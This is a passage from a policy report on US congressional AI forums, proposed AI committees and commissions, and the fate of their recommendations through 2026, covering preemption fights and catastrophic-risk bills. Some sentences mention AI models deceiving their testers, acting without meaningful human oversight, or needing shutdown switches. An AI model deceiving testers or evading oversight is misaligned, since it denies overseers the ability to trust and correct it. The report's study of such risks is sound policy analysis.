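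Luján is right about continuity, since the hosts of the AI Insight Forums heard from 169 people and then returned to their other work, with no permanent staff to follow up. He gave little detail on the harder question of how much power his select committee would have. He said it would "complement, not displace" existing committees, but he didn't specify its membership or detailed jurisdiction. If it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, the committees of jurisdiction could ignore it as easily as the roadmap.

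Others have proposed different bodies:

| Proposal | Backers | Who would belong | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Luján and Gallego | Senators from both parties | Hearings, coordination and policy recommendations |
| Joint select committee | Chris Van Hollen; Center for American Progress | Members of both chambers | For the Center, the danger of AI systems automating AI research |
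| Economy of the Future Commission | Mark Warner and Rounds | Ten members of Congress, outside experts and four non-voting deputy secretaries | Recommendations on jobs, training and competitiveness |
| Public-private commission on AI risk | Zoë Baird | People from both parties, inside and outside government | Options for the government's role |

The Center for American Progress has used the existing venues and also tried to create a new one. Its president attended the workforce forum in 2023, and in 2026 it published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

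Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Rounds introduced their bill to create an AI commission in March 2026. A commission would suit policy groups better than a select committee in one respect, because outsiders could be members instead of witnesses. Under the bill, each chamber's majority leadership would appoint three of the ten lawmakers and each minority leader two. Democrats would therefore choose six of the ten from January 2027, as Republicans would have done in 2026. The final report would be due 13 months after the bill became law, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*.

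That schedule is reasonable for studying job training, but a commission on catastrophic risk that took as long would report after Hinton's year had ended. Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) calls for Congress to set one up quickly, and cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as precedents for rapid consensus. It also calls for some immediate measures, such as independent reviewers inside AI companies. These would remove much of the objection about delay, provided that Congress doesn't use the commission as a reason to postpone them.

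Rather than wait for Congress, two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, host a bipartisan commission on AI and work. It is led by Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker. Its members come from business, labour, universities and government, and will spend about a year preparing advice for policymakers, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. The think tanks choose the subject and the participants, which they could not do at a senator's forum. They also have to raise the money, and they invite companies to contribute.

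### What January 2027 changes

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January. They won't need Republicans to investigate AI companies, since the majority controls the committees and their subpoena power. House Democratic committee leaders had already asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Democrats will need Republican support to pass legislation, because bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. The same article gives better odds to bills with support in both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act and Lieu and Moran's bill.

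Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed in late November, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In the House, much depends on Jeffries, whom Democrats nominated for speaker by 251 votes to 11, according to Mesa's *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (2026).

Daniel Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to restrain large technology companies and slow AI down, or "pragmatic" members of both parties could work to speed up its adoption. Castro plainly prefers the second, and calling its members "pragmatic" biases the comparison. His division is useful for a policy group deciding whom to approach, because Sanders and Obernolte would both call their work bipartisan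 but want very different laws. However, it leaves out people like Beyer, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who have backed research funding and safety rules together.

The House caucuses have less to do. Their registration lapses when a Congress ends, so the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus will need to register again about six weeks after its launch.

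## What laws and programmes followed?

By early December 2026, a month before its term was due to end, Congress had enacted very little of what the four senators and the House task force recommended. The clearest match is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish people's intimate images without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Congress also used the annual defence act passed in December 2025 to tell the Defense Department to prepare for AGI. Bills on research computing, performers' likenesses, privacy and the testing of powerful models had not become law.

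### When a venue deserves the credit

A match between a recommendation and a law is weak evidence that the recommendation led to the law. The senators and task force members looked for ideas that already had support in both parties, and those ideas were the most likely to pass anyway. A law should count as a result of the venue only if the bill began after the venue took up the idea, evidence connects the two, and no separate campaign or scandal explains the law at least as well. That evidence might be a sponsor crediting the venue, or one of its leaders drafting the bill from its recommendations.

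This strict test would miss cases where an aide heard an idea at a forum and wrote it into a bill without saying where it came from. But judging by timing alone would mean crediting the venues with almost everything Congress did on AI after 2023.

No law clearly passes the test. The table follows eleven recommendations.

| Recommendation | Source | Main bill or action | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
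|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared computing pool for researchers | Senate roadmap | CREATE AI Act | Pilot running; bill stuck after committee | Pilot already under way; bill not enacted |
| Money for the AI Safety Institute | Senate roadmap | 2026 spending package; AI Security and Innovation Act | Small sums; no law establishing it | Already under way; bill not enacted |
| Action on intimate deepfakes | Both | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law since May 2025 | Enacted, though already under way |
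| Protection of people's likenesses | Both | NO FAKES Act | Pending | Not enacted |
| Action on AI-generated election content | Senate roadmap | Three Senate bills of 2024 | Lapsed | Not enacted |
| A federal privacy law | Both | SECURE Data Act | Pending | Not enacted |
| An information-sharing centre for AI risks | Senate roadmap | "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse | White House programme with a narrower purpose | Partly done without Congress |
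| Rules on when to require pre-deployment evaluation | Senate roadmap | Several bills | Voluntary testing only | Not enacted |
| Study of AGI and its risks | Senate roadmap | Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Law, for the military only | Possibly because of the venue |
| Security mechanisms on advanced chips | Senate roadmap | Chip Security Act | In talks over the next defence act | Not enacted |
| A study of state and federal AI laws | House report | None known | No sign of a study | Not enacted |

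### Research computing and the standards centre

The CREATE AI Act has almost no open opponents but still hasn't passed. The House Science Committee first approved it on 11 September 2024, along with eight other AI bills (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Axios (2024) took the meeting as a sign that lawmakers wanted to act on AI that year. The full House never voted on the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025. In June 2026 the committee approved a new version by 29 votes to none, according to the House Science Committee Republicans, but the bill then stalled again. Obernolte had supplied the revised text, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who had also served on the task force, had added a requirement that its resources work together.

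The National Science Foundation has run a pilot version of the pool since January 2024, offering researchers datasets, cloud computing and places to test AI systems, according to MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*. The pilot began four months before the senators' roadmap, so it did not result from the roadmap.

Congress has funded the pilot without authorising it. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found $30 million for it in the fiscal 2026 spending package, which was awaiting final approval when they wrote. FedScoop later reported that Congress had mostly rejected President Trump's deep cuts to science agencies in that round, so the pilot probably got close to that amount. Its funding is fragile because it needs new money every year, and the administration appears to have withheld science funds at several agencies. Zoe Lofgren, who is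 in line to chair the Science Committee, wants future laws to be "more prescriptive" about how agencies spend.

The AI Safety Institute also predates the roadmap. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

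The 2026 spending package allowed the centre up to $10 million. The Great American AI Act draft would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A separate bill to establish the centre in law, the AI Security and Innovation Act, cleared the Science Committee in June. Obernolte offered an amendment to let the centre hire enough technical experts, but withdrew it.

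The centre has still been useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give it early access to unreleased models (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But no law requires the agreements or the centre itself, so a president could end both.

### Deepfakes, likenesses and privacy

Judged by timing alone, the TAKE IT DOWN Act looks like a success for the Senate forums. In May 2024, the four hosts supported considering legislation on intimate images shared without consent, and in June, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

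The roadmap may have helped the bill a little, but the campaign for it didn't need the roadmap. Members of Congress had been proposing laws against intimate deepfakes since before the forums began, and Cruz credited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had circulated fake nude pictures of her. The Senate first passed the bill two weeks before the House task force published its report. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and the Senate passed it again in February 2025. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2.

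A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026 and sent it to the House. Lau and colleagues attribute the vote to anger that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of such images. Here too, a scandal explains the timing better than a recommendation made 20 months earlier.

The NO FAKES Act, which would make companies liable for using a person's voice or likeness without permission, benefited less from support in both venues. Senators had published a draft before the seventh forum, and the House task force later suggested letting people protect their "identity-based rights", according to Kudrin and colleagues. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put the proposal into a much larger AI draft in March 2026, according to *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, a law firm article on Mondaq, so it had presumably not become law by then.

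The senators missed their deadline of the November 2024 vote to act on election deepfakes. The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on the day the roadmap came out. The first would have banned deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, the second would have required labels on political advertisements made with AI, and the third would have produced guidance for election officials. When Klobuchar asked the Senate in July to pass the first two without a formal vote, a Republican objected. The House task force took a broader approach and recommended a national system for verifying identity, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force, argued that the system would also reduce fraud. There is no sign that Congress acted on the recommendation.

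Congress has failed to pass a privacy law, although the parties agree on much of what it should contain. The senators wanted rules on data security, data brokers, consumers' rights over their data, and how much data companies can collect. In April 2026 House Republicans proposed many of the same things in the SECURE Data Act, according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). But their bill would override the privacy laws that at least twenty states have passed, and it would not let individuals sue. All nine original sponsors were Republicans. The roadmap had listed the subjects a privacy law should cover but left out the harder questions of who should enforce it and what should happen to state laws.

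### Information sharing, testing and AGI

The White House announced Gold Eagle in July 2026 to coordinate work on cybersecurity problems that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The senators had suggested a broader centre where companies and the government could monitor risks from AI itself. A company would have a reason to contact Gold Eagle if it found a software flaw with AI, but might not if its model had tried to deceive its testers.

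Federal law does not require anyone to test a model before releasing it. In May the White House considered an order to set up a voluntary federal review of new models, then postponed it. By July it was discussing voluntary standards with the leading companies, and in September six technology executives signed an accord with Trump that promised internal controls and outside auditors. In October CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The senators had asked committees to work out when testing should be compulsory, but the government has instead built a system in which testing is voluntary.

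The provision on AGI comes closest to meeting the test for credit. The defence act for fiscal 2026 told the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including the technologies that could lead to AGI, and propose how the military should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

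The senators had asked for something similar 19 months earlier, when few other official documents treated AGI as a policy issue. Mike Rounds, one of the four, also sits on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the defence act, so the roadmap could plausibly have influenced the law. But no public statement appears to connect the two, and the committee could easily have taken up AGI without the roadmap, since by 2025 AI companies were openly trying to build it.

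The law is also narrower than what the senators requested. They wanted Congress to estimate how likely AGI is and what risks it poses to the whole country, while the steering committee advises one department. A wider assessment may come from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026. Its head, Jay Clayton, promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

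Lawmakers may still act on chip security, which the senators had also wanted studied, before this Congress ends. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced chips are, and in November members were trying to add language from it and similar bills to the defence act for fiscal 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. They trace the new momentum to a scandal at Nvidia and concern about its sales to China, so even if the language passes, there will be little reason to credit the roadmap.

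### The fight over state laws

Kudrin and colleagues explain that the House task force listed several ways for Congress to override state AI laws, including a temporary ban on state action, but recommended only a study of state and federal AI laws. Five months later, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, defended the moratorium.

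The House passed the moratorium on state AI laws. In the Senate, Cruz tried to save it by tying it to broadband money, and Blackburn briefly agreed to a shorter version before turning against it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, since Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Still, the vote showed that Republicans could not ban state laws while offering little to replace them. They tried again that autumn, in the defence bill, and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

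Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it judged too burdensome. He also told agencies to challenge state laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. Neil Chilson, who supports preemption, conceded in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that the authority ultimately lies with Congress.

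In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes a blueprint that combined preemption with popular aims such as protecting children and holding down electricity prices. House Republican leaders endorsed the blueprint at once. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat generally friendly to the industry, said it lacked accountability for AI companies. Blackburn's draft, released the same month, would override state laws only where they conflicted with it.

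Obernolte wrote the June draft with Lori Trahan, who had not served on the task force. In return for the three-year freeze on state laws about building AI models, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. States could still regulate how people use the models. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The audit requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

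The two sponsors' compromise pleased few people outside the industry. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would affect California's rules on disclosing training data and parts of its law on labelling AI content. It would also turn the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules. For a safety group, this meant trading existing state laws for federal ones that might last only three years.

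The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety half of the draft, has run into the same dispute. Its sponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who had also served on the task force, wanted uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the midterms Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, which would let states be stricter, as the ACLU had wanted in 2024. By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

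Anthropic got a similar reaction in October, when it circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws, including California's main law on advanced AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, warned that the draft could make dangerous models even harder to block. Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language.

States keep adding AI laws that Congress would have to displace through preemption. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets," Andy Jung of TechFreedom said in May 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that month alone, California created systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Members of Congress could have learned from the task force's study which state laws conflicted and which merely differed before they started voting on whether to override them, though the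 study might not have settled the argument.

### Catastrophic-risk bills from outside the venues

Some senators who wanted stronger action on catastrophic risk didn't wait for the AI Working Group. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology and had been holding hearings on AI since the spring. On 8 September 2023, five days before the first forum, they published a framework that would require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. It would also let people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible.

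Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) sent their own framework to the four forum hosts in April 2024, a month before the roadmap. It addressed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. It would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those fields. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to know who their customers were. Developers would have to notify the government before training such a model, protect it against theft, and get a licence before releasing it.

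The framework from Romney and his colleagues was much more complete than the roadmap's section on AI risks. The hosts already had it, but they took up neither the licences nor the duty to notify. Romney and his colleagues, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill on 19 December 2024. That Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Strongest government power | How far it got |
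|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, September 2023 | A licence for the most advanced models | Refuse a licence | The senators later introduced narrower bills |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King's framework, April 2024; Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Safeguards and federal review before release | Stop a release | Lapsed after two weeks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Tests by the Energy Department before release | Bar a release; fines of at least $1 million a day | Referred to committee; not enacted |
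| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports | Suspend or restrict development | In committee; Trahan rewriting it |

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 evaluation bill is the closest to what Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell requested at the eighth forum. Developers of the largest models would have to give the Energy Department the information it needed to test them, including for loss of control and use by hostile states, and couldn't release a model without complying. The department would also have about a year to propose a permanent system of oversight. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year after introducing it.

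The FRONTIER Act is less strict about release but still gives the government some power to intervene. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

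Anthropic's October draft used almost the same thresholds but gave the government less power. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the danger would have to be imminent. Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act because clear evidence of imminent danger may not exist until it is nearly too late. Anthropic also promised to reconsider the thresholds.

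Senators also tried to pass safety bills quickly in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher. Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required companies to build a shutdown switch into advanced models and decide when to use it. Paul considered the duty too open-ended and asked whether doctors would need a switch for software that checks prescriptions. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, and that Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

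Paul had a fair point about drafting, since a law on shutdown switches has to say which systems it covers. But after nine forums and a 24-member task force, Kennedy had good reason to distrust the offer of another committee.

Another Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, but the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and their party leaders also stalled, and by 29 September it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

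The senators who worked outside the forums wrote stricter and much more specific proposals than the AI Working Group, but had no more success passing them. This counts against the idea that the roadmap failed mainly because it was vague, since committees could ignore detailed bills too.

### Why so little passed

The election calendar is the most obvious explanation. The roadmap came out less than six months before the 2024 election, and the House task force reported with only a few legislative days left in the year. In 2026 the House had one working week in mid-September before it broke for the midterms. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window to act before the vote as "essentially shut". Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 colleagues asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson said Congress couldn't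 rush AI legislation.

Elections also make parties less willing to share credit. Weeks before the midterms, Senate Democrats blocked a bill on the energy costs of data centres that the House had passed by 417 votes to 3. It got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Martin Heinrich, who had co-hosted the forums, called it "a messaging bill on the eve of an election" because it only required state regulators to consider making companies pay (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). He was right that the bill was weak, but an almost unanimous House vote would normally carry more weight in the Senate.

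In 2025 Congress had a full year without a national election to act on both documents, so the election calendar doesn't explain why it didn't do more. It passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the AGI provision, and spent much of its remaining effort on AI arguing about preemption.

Schumer's loss of the majority in January 2025 partly explains the lack of progress in the Senate that year, and Trump also came to office promising lighter regulation. But Schumer had controlled the Senate floor for seven months after publishing the roadmap, and two of his three partners were Republicans, whose party then took control. The change of majority does not explain the delay in the House. Obernolte was in the majority throughout, yet his bills had still not reached the floor by mid-September 2026, and he called the process "frustratingly slow".

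Committee rivalry slowed the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had to divide among several committees, but it mattered less for the bills that went to the Science Committee. That committee approved ten AI bills in June 2026, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* (Saxena counts eleven over the summer). Most votes were unanimous. Roll Call names only two dissenters, one against a bill on AI lessons in schools and the other against one on measuring data centres' energy and water use. The bills then needed floor time, which the committee couldn't provide.

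Bills like these probably did not get a vote because House leaders had no pressing reason to schedule them. Few voters will punish a party for leaving a research computing pool in its pilot stage. Obernolte's plan to combine the bills with the safety rules might make them important enough for a vote, but it would also draw them into the fight over state laws.

Disagreement on substance is a much stronger explanation for the failure of binding safety rules. In September 2026 Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and a safety law would probably need his signature. Republicans were divided over whether to require shutdown switches. Members of both parties wanted audits, but many Democrats wouldn't accept preemption in exchange for them. More educational meetings would not have resolved these conflicts, because most of those involved understood them well enough.

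The venues were meant to lead to legislation as well as to educate. The four senators said they wanted to lay a foundation for better understanding, and it would be unfair to judge the forums as if they were a committee with a bill to pass. But the senators also named bills they wanted passed, including the CREATE AI Act, and Schumer had hoped for legislation before the end of 2024. It is even harder to defend the House task force as purely educational. On the day its members released the report, Obernolte told reporters that it would "only be effective if future Congresses implement some of the recommendations".

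## Did taking part give policy groups influence?

Taking part gave policy groups access to lawmakers, and several groups later found versions of their requests in the Senate roadmap or the House report. No public evidence shows that either document would have been different if a particular group had not taken part. The best-documented case is the target of $32 billion a year for AI research, which came more from a federal commission's 2021 report than from the AI Insight Forums.

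### Access, agreement and influence

A group has access when lawmakers or their staff listen to it, which a guest list can prove. Agreement means a group's request matches what lawmakers later wrote, which anyone can check by comparing the group's statement with the final text. Influence is a stronger claim because it means the text would have been different without the group.

Evidence of influence is hard to get because no one can observe what the forums would have produced without a particular group. It would help to have an early draft that changed after a group commented on it, an aide's account of where a passage came from, or wording so unusual that only one group could have supplied it. The four senators published no drafts, and neither they nor their aides have publicly explained how they chose between competing requests.

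Agreement between a group's position and the roadmap can overstate the group's influence, because senators may have already held the same view or heard it from others. It can also miss influence, because a group may persuade senators to leave something out. If Marc Andreessen privately persuaded the forums' hosts not to propose licensing AI developers, the roadmap would look the same as it does now.

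### Where the $32 billion came from

The NSCAI, the federal advisory commission on AI, published the $32 billion figure in 2021 in *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of its final report. The commissioners asked the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached that amount in fiscal 2026, more than 30 times the just under $1 billion it had spent in fiscal 2020.

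NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* starts at $2 billion in fiscal 2022 and doubles each year to $32 billion in fiscal 2026, for a total of $62 billion. It doesn't divide the money between agencies. The commissioners noted that $32 billion would bring AI funding close to what the government spends on biomedical research, and they described all their funding figures as "initial estimates".

Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and Ylli Bajraktari was its executive director. In 2021 they founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to carry on the commission's work, and both attended two forums. Bajraktari told the second forum, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, that Congress must appropriate $32 billion for non-defence AI research "as recommended by NSCAI". Seven months later the senators put the same figure in their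 roadmap, citing the commission.

Every step so far is documented, but the conclusion that SCSP got the figure into the roadmap is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In his statement, Bajraktari thanked all four hosts for having already "led the charge in the Senate" on the commission's strategy, and mentioned that they had spoken at SCSP's technology summit the month before. Schumer had also wanted far more research money for years. The Computing Research Association (CRA), in *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021), noted that in the previous Congress he had introduced a bill to give the National Science Foundation an extra $100 billion over five years.

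### What the second forum agreed to

In its summary of the second forum, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that all the attendees agreed the government should spend at least as much as the commission had recommended, and it listed the amounts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. Accounts from that week don't quite support the claim that they all agreed on this.

Halfway through the session, Schumer told reporters that the participants had agreed on "at least $32 billion", according to FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023). Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023) also reports that he described the sum as a minimum. But he was more careful in his prepared remarks, *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, where he said that "almost all" of the experts had called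 for sustained investment and added the commission's figure himself.

The next day, Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* that there was universal agreement on investing "significant resources". He called $32 billion "one number mentioned" and said "just about everybody" considered it a minimum. A day later, he told a Washington Post event that "a broad spectrum of people on the panel" had agreed on significant resources, MeriTalk reported.

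A participant's account helps explain the differences. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told Henshall (2023), a reporter for TIME, that Schumer had asked for a show of hands on whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding. Everyone raised a hand, but the question didn't include an amount. Bajraktari had an incentive to claim that the room had endorsed his figure, yet he told FedScoop only that there was general agreement on spending more. He said the open issue was "how fast and how much".

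Most likely, everyone wanted more money, some people mentioned the commission's figure, and nobody objected strongly enough for the hosts to record it. The hosts were also looking for agreement. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told the ninth forum that he always made a point of highlighting areas of consensus, and he listed what he believed were that day's. Young had told Axios a week earlier that he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the guests disagreed about the government's role, according to Miller. A guest who wanted more research funding but had no opinion on the amount could easily end up in the roadmap as a supporter of $32 billion.

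The senators also changed the purpose of the money from research and development, which the commissioners had wanted, to "AI innovation". Their priorities for closing the gap included security grants for local elections, overdue maintenance at the federal standards agency and new computer systems for the officials who enforce export controls. SCSP had asked for research money, so this is modest evidence that the senators made their own choices about the target.

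### The money that followed

The roadmap came out more than halfway through fiscal 2024, the year for which the commission had recommended $8 billion. There is no sign that Congress passed the emergency AI spending the senators requested. Fiscal 2026, the target year for the $32 billion, ended on 30 September 2026. That year's spending package contained $30 million for the pilot of the shared computing pool and up to $10 million for the federal AI standards centre.

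Those two items come to about an eighth of one per cent of the $32 billion target. Agencies also pay for some AI research from their general budgets, but nothing Congress is known to have passed would bring the total close to the target. Congress came much closer to granting one of the commission's smaller requests, $30 million a year for the computing pool.

### What else SCSP asked for

If SCSP had unusual influence over the roadmap, we would expect the roadmap to include its less popular ideas too. The table compares Bajraktari's main requests at the second forum with the roadmap's text.

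| SCSP's request | What the senators recommended |
|---|---|
| $32 billion for non-defence AI research | The same figure, as a yearly minimum for "AI innovation" |
| The shared computing pool | The same |
| Full funding for the science programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act | The same, especially for programmes related to AI |
| More H-1B visas for skilled workers | Consider improving immigration for skilled workers |
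| A national commission on automation and work | A bill to collect data on automation, with an advisory board |
| A Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president | Nothing similar |
| An office to analyse global technology competition | Nothing similar |
| Regulation by existing agencies now, and perhaps a central authority later | Apply existing laws and look for gaps; no central authority |

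The senators adopted the requests that they or their colleagues had already supported. Schumer and Young had announced the plan that became the CHIPS and Science Act, as Henshall recounts, and Heinrich had introduced the bill for the computing pool. The senators passed over SCSP's plans to reorganise the White House, including the competitiveness council, which the NSCAI had also recommended, at a cost of only $2 million. An official commission's support was evidently not enough to get even a cheap idea into the roadmap.

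The evidence of influence is much stronger for the commission than for SCSP. The senators named the commission as their source and repeated its yearly steps. Without its report, they would probably still have asked for more research money, but would have had no obvious reason to choose $32 billion. Schmidt and Bajraktari helped produce that report, so they probably did affect the roadmap, but as leaders of a commission Congress had created, before their think tank existed.

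### Why licensing did not get as far

The senators left out Malo Bourgon's request for a federal licensing office. The closest they came was a passage on when the law should require evaluation before deployment. That passage can't safely be credited to groups worried about catastrophe, because some participants at the fourth forum had also suggested testing AI systems before deployment to find effects on civil rights and public safety, according to the hosts' summary.

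Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also supported licensing, and they released their framework before the first forum. Licensing still had several disadvantages compared with the spending target.

Most importantly, licensing had opponents among the forum participants. Licences would have cost AI companies money and taken time, and IBM and Andreessen Horowitz were against them. The senators had decided to publish only areas of consensus, so a request with few opponents, such as the one for research funding, had a large advantage. Universities could expect grants from a large research budget, and companies could expect contracts and trained staff. A manager at GDIT, a technology contractor, praised the roadmap's emphasis on "sustained federal investment" on the day it came out, MeriTalk reported. Matthew Biggs, the union president who asked for strict oversight of AI spending at the ninth forum,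 is the only participant known to have spoken against rushing to spend.

The target was also easier to put in writing than a licensing proposal. The senators could endorse it in one sentence that cited the commission and leave the appropriators to find the money, whereas endorsing licensing would have required them to say, at least roughly, which models needed a licence and who would issue it. The target's official source also helped, because a senator who quoted a bipartisan commission did not seem to be taking a company's side. Rounds, a Republican, recited the commission's yearly figures to reporters after the second forum, according to Henshall.

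Catastrophic risk was also hard to raise outside its own session. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Henshall that he tried at the second forum to discuss what he called a reckless race towards superintelligence, and that another guest shut him down. He told FedScoop that he was the only person who really brought the subject up and that another speaker explicitly said they shouldn't discuss it. The objection may have been reasonable, since the day's subject was innovation. Schumer's prepared closing remarks did mention the danger that AI "goes off the rails altogether". But only two senators besides the hosts are on record as attending the session set aside for that danger, so postponing the discussion meant holding it before a much smaller audience.

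Congress has provided neither the $32 billion nor a licensing office, so the two requests differ much less in practice than on paper.

### What political scientists have found

In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They found that some kinds of witness provide more analytical information than others. They also found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which ones they choose, so an invitation to testify partly reflects the purposes of the people who sent it.

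That lesson applies well to the forums. Schumer had good reason to invite people who wanted more research spending, because he wanted it too. The study's findings about what witnesses contribute are harder to apply, because hearings leave a public record that researchers can analyse, while the forums left only written statements and a one-paragraph summary of each discussion. Partisan motives also probably mattered less in choosing the forums' guests, since two of the four hosts were Republicans, whereas the majority party runs committee hearings.

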